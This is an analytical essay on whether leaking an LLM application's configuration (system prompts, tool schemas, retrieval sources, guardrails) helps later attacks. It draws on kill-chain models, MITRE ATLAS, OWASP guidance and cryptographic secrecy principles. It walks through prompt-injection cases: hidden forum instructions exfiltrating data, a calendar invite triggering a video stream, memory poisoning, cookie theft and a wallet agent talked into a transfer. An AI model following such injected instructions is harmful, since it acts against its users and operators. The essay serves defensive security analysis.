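# Configuration disclosure as a first step in attacks on LLM applications

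## What an LLM application's configuration contains and how outsiders learn it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces further text. An LLM application is a product, such as a coding assistant or a customer support chatbot, that combines an LLM with its own instructions, data and tools. If the model chooses and calls tools over several steps, the application is an agent.

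Users of these products normally see only the conversation, not the application's configuration. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, which the application places before the user's message. Tool schemas give the name, description and parameters of each function the model may call. Retrieval sources are the document stores or databases from which the application fetches text for the model. Guardrail settings control the rules, filters or second models that block unwanted inputs, outputs or actions. Configuration disclosure occurs when an outsider learns any part of this configuration through a leak, publication or inference. It concerns security researchers because an attacker might use it for reconnaissance, which means gathering information about a target to plan or steer a later step.

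A hypothetical airline has a support agent on its website. The system prompt tells the model to be courteous, to confirm who a passenger is before discussing a booking, and to approve refunds of up to $200 without asking staff. The agent has tools to look up a booking, issue a refund and send an email. It retrieves information from the airline's public fare rules and from an internal handbook on how support staff handle unusual cases.

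### How the application assembles the model's context

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes an LLM as a function from one sequence of tokens to another, and defines the context as the input sequence for a single run of the model. The agent puts the system prompt at the front of that sequence on every run. The system prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is several hundred lines long and covers topics such as editing, planning and sandboxing.

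Developers write tool schemas separately from the system prompt, but OpenAI and Anthropic both combine the two. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that OpenAI inserts function definitions into the system message and bills them as input tokens. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a similar process, in which the service builds one system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and any system prompt the developer supplied. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and asks for at least three or four sentences per tool, covering when the model should use it, when it should not, and what it will not return. OpenAI suggests checking whether an intern could use the function from the description alone. An outsider who obtains a schema written to this standard therefore also has good documentation of the tool.

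The system prompt can also vary between sessions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent that assembles its prompt at the start of a session from sections on identity, tools, safety rules and changing context, leaving out any whose conditions are not met. Someone who obtains the prompt from one session may therefore have only part of what the developer wrote.

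Suppose a passenger writes to the airline's agent that her flight was cancelled and she wants her money back. The application searches the fare rules and the handbook for passages on cancellations and adds them to the context along with her message. The model can only produce text, so to look up her booking it writes a structured request that names the lookup tool and gives her booking reference. The airline's code runs the lookup, adds the booking record to the context and runs the model again. The model then requests a refund and, after that, a confirmation email, and the airline's code carries out each request. Finally, the model writes its reply to the passenger.

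By the end of this exchange, the context holds the airline's instructions, three tool schemas, pieces of an internal handbook, a booking record and the passenger's words, all in one sequence of tokens. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that modern models use role tags to label each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself, and that each role carries a different authority. System prompts outrank user messages, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than commands. But the tags sit in the same sequence as everything else, and the paper finds that models do not track them robustly and infer where text came from partly by how it sounds.

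A database engine can keep a query separate from the data a visitor types into a form, so that it never runs the data as a command. David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that an LLM has no such separation: "there is only ever 'next token'". This affects secrecy as well as control, because the refund limit is ordinary text in the model's input and the model can reproduce it in its output.

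### What each part would tell an outsider

An outsider who read the airline's system prompt would learn the refund limit and the order of the checks. A fraudster could use the limit to tell which claims go through without a person looking at them. The prompt doesn't show whether the fraudster could also get around the limit. If the $200 limit is only in the prompt, it depends on the model obeying it. If the refund function's own code also rejects larger amounts, persuading the model to ignore the limit gains the fraudster nothing. OpenAI advises developers to move work from the model into code where they can, and gives the example of a refund function that receives the order number from the application instead of letting the model fill it in.

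The tool schemas would show what the agent can do and what inputs each action needs. An email tool that writes only to the address on the booking is a modest risk, but one that lets the agent choose the recipient could send a passenger's data to anyone. David C describes the worst case for a manipulated agent as whatever would happen if the attacker were given its tools directly, and the schemas are a fair description of what the attacker could then do.

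The airline's use of an internal handbook as a retrieval source, and roughly what the handbook covers, are facts about the application's design. The handbook's passages may themselves be confidential, for example if they list when staff waive a fee. If the airline runs a filter over incoming messages, an outsider who saw its guardrail settings would learn what the filter looks for and therefore what it lets through.

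In a well-built application, none of this includes a password. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) places the function code, the service addresses and the credentials in the system that surrounds the model. The airline's code holds the key to the payment service, so the model can request a refund without having the key. But MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, notes that agents' configuration files can contain credentials for external services. It distinguishes harvesting such secrets from learning how the agent works.

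A leaked password gives an attacker access by itself, while a leaked refund limit or tool description gives knowledge that may or may not lead to access. Nobody needs an experiment to establish that a leaked password helps an attacker, so the open question about configuration disclosure is whether facts about the application's design also help.

### How configuration gets out

Some developers publish their system prompts, and outsiders study them to learn about the company as much as the software. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, reports that Anthropic posts current and earlier system prompts for its consumer Claude applications, but not for Claude Code or Claude Cowork. He compared two versions line by line and found a long new section on copyrighted works, which he connects to a lawsuit that music publishers had just brought.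 Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, does a similar analysis using an unofficial copy from a public collection of leaked prompts, and argues that changes over time reveal product design decisions.

An agent that runs on a customer's computer may store its instructions and tool settings there, and programmers sometimes put such files in public code repositories. MITRE's list of what adversaries may collect from publicly accessible files includes system prompts, tool settings, deployment settings and "skills" (packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent a new ability).

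Exposed servers and dashboards can reveal the configuration to an outsider who never interacts with the model or the product. If the airline's engineers left the page where they edit the agent open to the internet without a login, a visitor could read the prompt, the schemas and the filter settings in one place.

Some systems also list their tools on purpose. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard by which agents discover and call external tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), and the latest version dates from July 2026. In the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, a host is the LLM application, a client is the connector inside it, and a server is the service that offers data, prompt templates or tools. An agent cannot call a tool it does not know about, so disclosure is part of the design. The *Tools* chapter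 of the current specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires every server with tools to answer a listing request with the tools available to the requesting client. Each tool's definition includes a name, a description and the expected parameters.

If the airline offered its three tools to travel agencies through an MCP server, every agency's software could read the refund tool's schema before calling it. But the specification lets a server vary the list of tools according to the caller's authorization, so an agency with permission only to look up bookings might never see the refund tool. The same chapter requires servers to validate all tool inputs and implement access controls, which protects the refund tool even from callers who know how it works.

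Outsiders can also obtain configuration by interacting with the application, which is called extraction. In the simplest case, the model's reply contains the hidden text. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) counts a prompt as leaked whether the output is verbatim, nearly verbatim or only equivalent in meaning, and whether it comes in one reply or in pieces over several. Extraction does not always require an attack. When Willison asked Claude about a tool that the published prompt no longer mentioned, the model described the rules for that tool and said they came from feature-specific blocks that the application adds after the published part. Willison accepts this account, and it is plausible. But a model can convincingly describe instructions that do not exist, and an outsider who has only the model's output cannot easily tell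 whether they are real.

Finally, an application reveals some of its configuration through its normal behavior. If the airline's agent settles every claim under $200 immediately and passes every larger one to staff, a few customers comparing their results would find the limit without asking about it. An agent that requests a booking reference and a surname reveals which inputs its lookup tool takes. Outsiders can also infer a lot from an image generator's output. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a method that reconstructs a user's prompt from the finished picture.

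The security organisation OWASP now takes a similarly broad view. SecureFlag explains that OWASP's 2026 list of risks for LLM applications covers every kind of hidden context, whether an attacker extracts, infers or reconstructs it.

### Prompt injection, and leaks of other kinds

The later attack that disclosure might help is most often prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. This is possible because the model receives instructions and data in one sequence. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text. For example, a customer might try to persuade the airline's agent that the refund limit no longer applies. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in content that the model reads while working. David C describes a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, which a recruiter's system then treats as an order to approve the candidate.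 An attacker could do the same at the airline through a free-text field in a booking record. NIST notes that indirect injection often harms the application's own user, who has done nothing unusual.

How well such text works depends on which role the model assigns to it. Ye and her co-authors built classifiers that estimate this role from the model's internal state. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time when the measured confusion about roles was lowest and 70 percent when it was highest.

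Nayan and colleagues treat prompt injection and configuration disclosure as different objectives, and warn that success at one does not establish success at the other. For example, an agent might reveal its whole prompt and still refuse an improper refund. The two are easy to confuse, partly because each can serve the other. An attacker may use injection to obtain the system prompt, or use the system prompt to prepare an injection.

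Configuration disclosure also differs from two other kinds of leak. If the airline's model output a stranger's telephone number that it had memorised from a web page, that would be leakage of training data, which is in the model whichever company uses it. If the agent gave one passenger another's itinerary, that would be leakage of users' data. NIST treats all three as information extraction, and observes that the techniques for stealing prompts can also extract documents and database rows from the context. The harms differ, however. Exposing an itinerary harms the passenger directly, whereas exposing the refund limit does most of its harm, if any, through what someone does next.

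### The two questions

Security writers often assume that disclosure makes a later attack more likely to succeed. Nayan and colleagues state in their introduction that prompt leakage can weaken safety controls and enable targeted follow-on attacks, but their experiments measure how well a detector catches extraction, not what an attacker gains from it. In a January 2026 article on Microsoft's Copilot Studio agents, the company's Defender researchers describe an attacker who questions a public support chatbot to learn its tools and knowledge sources, then extracts the customer information those sources hold. They present this as a realistic scenario based on observed and emerging techniques. The scenario shows how disclosure could lead to data theft, but not that the attacker would have failed by requesting the customer data directly.

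Testing whether knowledge of the configuration helps an attacker requires comparing the same attack on the same application with and without that knowledge. For the airline, the test would be whether people who have read the system prompt obtain more improper refunds, or obtain them in fewer attempts, than people who have not.

Even if knowing the configuration helps an attacker, keeping it secret may not prevent that gain. The airline may hide its prompt perfectly and still reveal the $200 limit through the refunds it pays. Secrecy works as a defence only if it keeps the useful facts from people who are trying to learn them, and those people do worse without them.

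## Where attack-stage models place reconnaissance

An attack-stage model, or kill chain, divides an attack into stages so that defenders can look for a way to stop it at each one. The best known is the Cyber Kill Chain, which the American defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011 to describe intrusions into computer networks. In its seven stages, the intruder researches the target, builds a malicious file, delivers it, uses it to exploit a weakness, installs software on the victim's machine, opens a channel for sending commands, and carries out the purpose of the attack, such as stealing data. The research stage, called reconnaissance, comes first because an intruder who knows nothing about the target cannot tell what to build or whom to send it to.

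The chain metaphor implies that every stage is necessary. If so, a defender can stop an attack by reliably blocking any one stage, so hiding information about the system could be enough by itself. But if attackers can skip a stage, blocking it stops only those who would have relied on it. Security researchers have adapted the kill chain to LLM applications, and their versions put reconnaissance in different places.

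### Reconnaissance before the attack

NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* stays close to Lockheed Martin's order. The framework's five stages are recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. The attacker first maps the system, then puts malicious text somewhere the model will read it. In the hijack stage, the model reads that text and its output begins to serve the attacker. The text may then persist in a memory or database, where it can take effect again. In the impact stage, the hijacked output triggers a real action, such as a payment or an email. For agents, the framework adds an iterate/pivot branch, in which an attacker can use one hijack to poison more data sources or rewrite the agent's goals.

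NVIDIA lists five things an attacker wants to know during reconnaissance: how outside data can reach the model, which tools or MCP servers the application uses, which open-source libraries it includes, where its guardrails are and how they work, and what kinds of memory it has. Knowing the application's retrieval sources, tool schemas and guardrail settings would give an attacker much of the first, second and fourth. The list does not include the wording of the system prompt, although the prompt could contain some of this information.

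At this stage, NVIDIA recommends that developers limit access to authorised users, watch for inputs that look like probing, train models to resist attempts to elicit sensitive information, and keep system prompts, guardrail details and component names out of the application's outputs. It reasons that attackers who can observe more of the system's behaviour can make their next steps more precise. This is plausible, but NVIDIA gives no measurement of how much precision an attacker gains or loses.

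The company's worked example shows more clearly which facts matter. An attacker wants to steal data from an application that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The attacker learns from the documentation that the document database holds valuable information behind access controls, then finds through testing that the application also collects comments from a developer forum, that its web page may let data out, and that it does not filter certain hidden characters. The attacker writes a forum post containing a hidden instruction. When another user asks about a related topic, the application retrieves the post together with internal documents, the model follows the instruction, and the user's browser sends the data to the attacker's server.

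Knowing which forum the application reads helps this attacker, since a post elsewhere would achieve nothing. But the useful facts come from documentation and testing, so hiding the system prompt completely would not prevent the attack. NVIDIA suggests mitigations for every stage of the example except recon. Some, such as processing forum posts separately from internal documents, do not depend on the attacker's ignorance. However, a filter that detects injected instructions could be easier to evade for someone who knows how it works.

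### Reconnaissance inside the application

Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, treat prompt injection as the opening of a longer attack. They use the word promptware for any input, including images and audio, that exploits an LLM application's permissions to cause malicious activity. The January 2026 version of their model had five stages:

1. Initial access, in which the malicious input enters the model's context.
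2. Privilege escalation, in which a jailbreak gets the model to do things its training taught it to refuse.
3. Persistence, in which the instructions survive beyond a single run of the model.
4. Lateral movement, in which they spread to other users, applications or devices.
5. Actions on objective, such as stealing data or making a payment.

This version had no reconnaissance stage, although it drew on the Cyber Kill Chain. A February revision expanded the model to seven stages. It made command and control, previously described as the most advanced form of persistence, a separate stage and added reconnaissance as the third stage, after initial access and privilege escalation.

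Reconnaissance comes so late in the promptware model because the term means something different there. In the Cyber Kill Chain, a person studies the target before attacking. In the promptware model, the malicious input makes the application's own LLM examine its context during the attack. The input must first reach the LLM, and the LLM must comply with it. Nassi and colleagues give the example of an instruction on a compromised website, written by someone who does not know which application will read it. The instruction can have the LLM look for files, tools such as a terminal, places to store text permanently, and harmful actions the application could perform. The attack then continues according to what the LLM finds.

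Suppose the airline's support agent could browse the web and opened such a page. The refund tool's schema would already be in the model's context, and the model could use the schema without anyone outside the airline reading it. The attack would involve no configuration disclosure, so hiding the schema from outsiders would not prevent it.

This also explains why the two models come with such different advice. Nassi and colleagues review 21 classes of defence and find none against reconnaissance, whereas NVIDIA recommends four. NVIDIA's measures mostly limit what people outside the application can observe, but reconnaissance inside the application can proceed without anyone outside observing anything. A developer could still limit what such reconnaissance finds by giving the agent only the tools it needs for the current task. Nassi and colleagues list this measure, but as a defence against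 lateral movement.

Attack-stage models also describe reconnaissance as optional. In many attacks, the attacker plans all the later steps for a particular application while writing the malicious input, so the attack doesn't require the LLM to gather more information.

### One case in thirty-six

Nassi and colleagues classified 36 incidents and studies dated from February 2023 to January 2026. Most are demonstrations by security researchers, often against widely used products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Adding up the entries in their table of cases gives these totals:

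| Period | Cases | With four or more stages | With reconnaissance | With persistence | With command and control | With lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 36 | 22 | 1 | 17 | 2 | 11 |

The paper's abstract gives "at least twenty-one" cases with four or more stages, one fewer than the table. Attacks became longer over these three years, but persistence and lateral movement account for almost all of the added length. Every case ends with an action on the attacker's objective, and 35 of the 36 involve no reconnaissance.

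The exception is a demonstration from August 2024, labelled APwT, which Nassi wrote with two other colleagues. The attack began with a jailbreak typed directly into an application. The model then examined its context to identify assets and decide the next steps, and the attack ended in a denial of service and changes to a database table. The demonstration shows that this kind of reconnaissance can work, but no one else's attack in the collection used it.

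The count of one case in 36 leaves out whatever the attackers learned beforehand, so it can't show that attackers rarely need to know an application's configuration. The two attacks analysed in detail illustrate the problem.

In a demonstration published in August 2025, researchers including Nassi sent a victim a Google Calendar invitation that contained malicious instructions. Google Assistant read the invitation when the victim asked about upcoming events, and the victim's later thanks triggered it to open a Zoom call that streamed video of the victim. Nassi and colleagues record no reconnaissance, but the invitation contained the assistant's internal name for the function that opens links, so the researchers knew part of a tool schema when they wrote it. The demonstration does not show whether they needed the name, since a plain description of the action might have worked as well.

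The other attack, from October 2024, used a web page to make ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory. From then on, ChatGPT fetched new commands from a public website whenever the user started a conversation. This case has no reconnaissance stage either, but it relied on memory and browsing, which any user could see, so the attacker may not have needed to learn any hidden configuration.

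A third case, the 2025 ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, depended on a guardrail setting, the application's list of trusted domains. One of the domains had expired, and an attacker could buy it for $5 and use it to receive customer data. The attacker had to know that the domain was on the list, but the table shows no reconnaissance for this attack. Keeping the list secret might have delayed the discovery, but renewing the domain or removing it from the list would have closed this route even if the list had been public.

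Attackers also learn from failure. In November 2024, someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to transfer about $47,000. This was the 482nd attempt. Earlier failures may have shown which approaches the agent resisted, but the classification has no category for knowledge gained from failed attacks.

The choice of targets also matters, because researchers who attack ChatGPT or Copilot can open an account and study the product for as long as they like. An attacker who plants text for an unfamiliar company's internal agent cannot do this, and might have more use for reconnaissance inside the application. A collection dominated by well-known products would contain few attacks on such agents.

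### How MITRE classifies the techniques

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue that includes the entry on agent configuration, covers both kinds of reconnaissance. It groups techniques under 16 tactics, or attacker goals. Reconnaissance is first in the sequence and covers gathering information to plan future operations. Discovery is tenth, well after initial access, and covers what an attacker learns about an environment once inside it.

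The techniques for discovering an agent's configuration date from September 2025, when MITRE added a group of entries that it had developed with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) also introduced a maturity rating for every technique. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise, in which testers act as attackers, or in a demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident. The July 2026 release gives these ratings:

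| Technique | What the attacker learns | Tactic | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | Which data sources a RAG system uses | Reconnaissance | Demonstrated |
| Discover AI Agent Configuration | An agent's settings, including its tools and services | Discovery | Demonstrated |
| Its sub-technique Embedded Knowledge | Which data sources the agent can access | Discovery | Demonstrated |
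| Its sub-technique Tool Definitions | Which tools the agent has, and so what it can do | Discovery | Demonstrated |
| Its sub-technique Activation Triggers | Which keywords or events start the agent | Discovery | Demonstrated |
| Its sub-technique Call Chains | Which routes lead from user input or model output to code that runs | Discovery | Demonstrated |
| Discover LLM System Information | The system prompt, special characters and meaningful keywords | Discovery | Demonstrated |
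| Extract LLM System Prompt | The system prompt | Exfiltration | Feasible |

MITRE added Call Chains in March 2026. None of the techniques has the highest rating, so by MITRE's assessment nobody had yet used them in a real attack. However, the ratings are a poor guide to how often a technique is used. MITRE lists obtaining a system prompt twice, once as part of Discover LLM System Information and once as a separate technique. Both entries describe the same methods, questioning the model or finding a configuration file, but one is rated Demonstrated and the other only Feasible. Even Demonstrated may be too low, given the public collections of leaked product prompts that writers such as Breunig study.

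The difference in tactic reflects the attacker's purpose. Under Exfiltration, MITRE treats the prompt as valuable intellectual property, so losing it hurts the developer even if no other attack follows. Under Discovery, the attacker wants to understand what the system can do and get around its guardrails. OWASP's entry on prompt leakage addresses the separate question of whether developers should treat the prompt as a secret.

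A technique's place in the sequence is not reliable evidence of when attackers use it. MITRE describes Discovery as information-gathering after a compromise, yet one of its suggested ways to discover an agent's configuration is to ask the agent about its tools. A customer could do that in the airline's public chat without having compromised anything. If the same customer asked questions to find out which documents the agent consults, MITRE would class the technique as Reconnaissance.

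The step-by-step case studies in ATLAS, including a demonstration against Microsoft's Copilot Studio, vary in the same way. In one on Google's Gemini, researchers begin with reconnaissance, probing the interface to understand how it selects and runs its agents. The promptware paper records no reconnaissance for the calendar attack, although the assistant in that attack also runs on Gemini.

Another case study, of Lenovo's customer service chatbot Lena, has eleven steps, none of which is reconnaissance or discovery. The researchers used a single prompt to make Lena produce a reply containing code, which ran in a human support agent's browser and sent out the cookie that kept the agent logged in. But the prompt asked for formats that Lenovo's server expected, so the researchers must have known, worked out or guessed something about how the server processed replies.

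In a third case study, a malicious email enters Copilot's retrieval database before the model reads it. Persistence therefore comes before execution, the reverse of their order in ATLAS's sequence of tactics.

The catalogue gives a more specific account than the kill chains of how configuration might be useful to attackers. For example, according to the entry on tool definitions, these can reveal a way to get data out, such as an email tool, and help attackers find the agents most worth attacking. The entry on call chains describes attackers who identify a weakness in a common software framework and then scan for applications that use it in a vulnerable way. Disclosure could therefore help an attacker choose between targets even if it made no difference to the chance of success against any one of them. An experiment that repeats the same attack on one application, with and without knowledge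 of its configuration, would miss this benefit.

But these entries describe what attackers may do with the information, and a maturity rating is not a test of that claim. A technique for listing an agent's tools can be rated Demonstrated once someone shows that it works, whether or not the list proves useful. LLM Prompt Crafting, in which attackers use their knowledge of a system to write prompts that bypass its defences, is rated Realized. Yet one case that MITRE files under it concerns AI companies that wrote large sets of prompts to train their own models on Claude's answers. The rating confirms that attackers write prompts for a purpose, but not that they first learned a target's configuration.

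### Whether later stages depend on reconnaissance

Lockheed Martin's order describes a person planning an attack, and the promptware order describes an injected instruction taking effect inside an application, so both can be right. A single attack could include both kinds of reconnaissance. A fraudster might learn from the airline's help pages that the support agent reads the notes on a booking, then write a note that makes the model check which tools it has. An attack could also include neither kind, if the fraudster just asks for an improper refund and the agent grants it.

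McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, abandons the fixed order. The paper compares its own scheme with the promptware kill chain and notes that the stages "are optional and need not run in order". McHugh, who works at the AI security company Preamble, breaks an injection down into components, such as how it reaches the model, how it hides and how the results return to the attacker. Reconnaissance is one possible goal of the malicious instruction, along with others such as theft and denial of service. As in ATLAS, finding out about tools and stealing the system prompt fall into different categories, here reconnaissance and exfiltration.

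An analyst using this scheme lists the goals of an attack. Their order matters only if a later goal depends on an earlier one, for instance if the attacker needs to know which tools are available before telling the agent to read a file. This is more useful than a kill chain, which puts the stages in the same order for every attack, because the analyst has to consider whether a particular later step depends on a particular piece of information.

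McHugh's scheme describes attacks but does not explain why they succeed. McHugh leaves it to future work to relate an attack's components to its success rate on different models, but recommends that testers change one component at a time. Measuring the value of disclosure likewise requires comparing the same attack with and without the disclosed configuration.

Let *r* be the proportion of attackers who learn the configuration, *s* their success rate, and *t* the success rate of attackers who do not. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the overall success rate is *rs* + (1 − *r*)*t*. Perfect secrecy would reduce it to *t*, a fall of *r*(*s* − *t*).

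In a strict chain, nobody succeeds without reconnaissance, so *t* is zero and perfect secrecy stops every attack. If instead half of attackers learn the configuration, and 12 percent of them succeed compared with 10 percent of the others, perfect secrecy would reduce the overall success rate from 11 percent to 10. These figures are invented, but both situations are compatible with a model that lists reconnaissance as a stage.

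The gap between *s* and *t* probably depends on the fact in question. In NVIDIA's example, an attacker who didn't know that the application read the forum would have had little reason to post there, and a post anywhere else might never have reached the model, so the gap could be large. For ChatGPT's memory feature, the gap would be close to zero because every attacker could already know about it. For the wording of a system prompt, the gap could fall anywhere between the two, and the stage models don't indicate which end is more likely.

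## The argument over secrecy as a defence

Whether secrecy can protect a configuration depends partly on how long the secret lasts. Cryptographers have argued since the nineteenth century about which secrets last, and current advice to developers about system prompts closely follows their answer.

### Keys and designs

A cipher combines a method for scrambling messages with a key, a word or number that the sender and receiver feed into the method. In *La cryptographie militaire*, an 1883 article in a French military journal, Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for an army's cipher. Three concern convenience. The cipher should work by telegraph, be easy to use, and need only one person to carry and operate it. The other three concern security. The cipher should be unbreakable in practice, if not in mathematical theory. The method should not need to be secret, so that it can fall into enemy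 hands without harm. The correspondents should be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like.

The requirement that the cipher should not need secrecy became Kerckhoffs's principle. Petitcolas's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the modern form, which is that security must depend only on the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Kerckhoffs's reason was practical, since an army has to issue its tables, codebooks and machines to many officers, and any battle could put a copy in enemy hands. He wanted the French army to give up its codebook and adopt a method that military schools could teach openly.

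Some experts argued that a wartime order needs to stay secret for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. Kerckhoffs objected that once the enemy has broken one message, they can immediately read every later message encrypted with the same key. A configuration that takes an attacker an afternoon to obtain has the same weakness. The delay protects the application only for that afternoon, and if the attacker publishes the configuration, other attackers can use it immediately.

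*Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (Shannon, 1949) made the principle a mathematical assumption. It defines a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations, one for each key, and assumes that the enemy knows the family and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender chose. Shannon called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually.

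Shannon also considered an enemy who does not know the system. Such an enemy can list the ciphers the sender might be using, give each a probability, and treat the choice among them as part of the key. So a secret design adds some protection in Shannon's theory, but how much depends on how many designs the enemy finds plausible.

In a 1975 tutorial on protecting information in computers, Saltzer and Schroeder made "open design" one of their eight design principles. They argued that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, and not on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and a sceptical user can check whether it is adequate. They added that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret.

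A key can stay secret because it is short and few people need it. If someone steals it, the owner can choose another and the cipher works as well as before. A key's strength is also often easy to calculate. Saltzer and Schroeder count 456,976 possible four-letter passwords, which might be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second would get through them all in under half a second. By contrast, everyone who builds or maintains a system has to know its design, and replacing the design can mean rebuilding the product. It is also hard to estimate how long an outsider would take to work the design out. Keys can be hard to replace too, and Kerckhoffs warned that an army should not count on changing them during a long campaign.

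### Whether a system prompt is a key or a design

A system prompt resembles a key in that the developer can reword it in minutes, which could stop an attack that depends on the exact words. But rewording the airline's prompt would not change the $200 refund limit, the order of the identity checks or the agent's ability to issue refunds. A fraudster cares about these facts, and the airline can change them only by changing how it handles refunds.

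In other ways the prompt is much more like a design than a key. In Shannon's model, the sender and receiver share the key through a separate channel that the enemy is assumed to be unable to intercept, whereas an LLM application puts the prompt in the same sequence of tokens as the attacker's message. The airline uses the same rules for every passenger, so an attacker can use one disclosure in any number of conversations. The prompt also affects every reply, so ordinary use reveals some of its contents.

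The refund limit is also easier to guess than a good key. If the fraudster assumes that it is a multiple of $50 and no more than $1,000, there are only 20 possibilities, fewer than the 26 for a one-letter password.

Tool schemas are even less like keys. Changing a tool's parameters means changing the code that uses them, and an MCP server gives the schemas to every authorised client. The keys in an LLM application are its credentials, which a developer can keep out of the model's context and replace if they are stolen.

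### OWASP's advice

*LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in OWASP's 2025 list of risks, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. On this view, the risk comes from what the developer has entrusted to the prompt, and disclosure only exposes mistakes the developer has already made. One such mistake is to put a password in the prompt. Another is to list there what each kind of user may do, with no other check, which leaves authorisation to a model that an attacker may be able to persuade.

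OWASP adds that attackers who cannot see the exact wording "will almost certainly be able to determine many of the guardrails" by using the application and observing the results. This is plausible for simple rules such as the refund limit, but OWASP gives no measurements.

Its remedies would all still work if the prompt became public. Developers should keep credentials, user roles and permission structures out of the prompt, and enforce authorisation in ordinary code whose decisions are predictable and auditable. A separate system should inspect the model's output. Where tasks need different levels of access, developers should divide them among several agents, each with only the privileges it needs, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles.

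Two of OWASP's examples fit this argument badly. In one, a bank's prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day, and OWASP writes that this information allows attackers to exceed the limit. But if the bank's payment system enforces the limit, knowing the figure only helps someone stay just below it. If only the prompt enforces it, an attacker might exceed it without having seen the prompt. In the other example, an attacker extracts a prompt that forbids the model to run code, then uses prompt injection to bypass the rule. OWASP does not explain why the injection would have failed without the extraction. The entry makes a good case for moving controls out of the prompt, but provides little evidence on how much disclosure helps an attacker.

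In OWASP's August 2026 edition, the entry became LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure (OWASP, 2026). OWASP now advises developers to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable" and to treat none of it as secret, according to the new text quoted in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the security company Invicti. This extends the 2025 advice from the system prompt to the rest of the hidden context.

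The new edition pays more attention to what an attacker can do after a disclosure. According to Invicti, OWASP now says exposure amplifies other risks, because knowing the application's logic makes prompt injection more targeted and knowing its tool schemas gives an attacker more to misuse. According to SecureFlag, severity ranges from informational, if the context holds no secrets or security-relevant logic, to critical, if it holds credentials or if authorisation depends on the context staying hidden. SecureFlag also describes an attacker who obtains only the tool schemas. This attacker has no password and has broken no access rule, but now has specific tools and parameters to target.

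OWASP may also have slightly narrowed what it rules out. The 2025 entry says that developers should not use the prompt as a security control. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, reports that the 2026 advice is not to use hidden context as the *sole* control for authorisation or policy enforcement. That wording allows secrecy as an additional layer.

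The entry's fall from seventh to eighth place is weak evidence of how much harm disclosure does. Three-quarters of the ranking comes from a vote by practitioners. The rest comes from 7,714 recorded incidents, of which OWASP could classify 6,639, and counting incidents does not show which attacks would have failed without a disclosure.

### The case for secrecy

Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged in a footnote that not everyone accepted open design, especially people used to military security. These critics generally agreed that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance, but some still wanted to keep the design secret because this could make break-ins harder and, above all, more likely to be detected. A developer can follow both pieces of advice by building an application that stays secure even if its configuration is disclosed, and still keeping the configuration secret.

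Whether this is worthwhile depends on what secrecy costs the defenders. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, compares two slogans: "no security through obscurity", which is popular among computer security experts, and the Second World War's "loose lips sink ships". In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), the message announcing his article, Swire, a law professor, concludes that both are often wrong. His model considers how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, which gives four cases:

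| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Parts of one configuration can belong in different cells. The airline's fare rules are in the public domain. Its refund limit is closer to the military case, since publishing the figure could help a fraudster and would hardly help anyone protect the airline. The list of trusted domains in the ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce fits the information-sharing case. Publishing it could have shown an attacker which expired domain to buy, but a customer could also have noticed the expired domain and reported it.

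It is less clear whether the wording of a system prompt should be kept secret. Publishing a prompt helps defenders if capable outsiders read it and report its flaws. Outsiders are likely to do this for a famous product but less likely to do it for an airline's support agent, so the airline would lose little outside review by keeping its prompt private.

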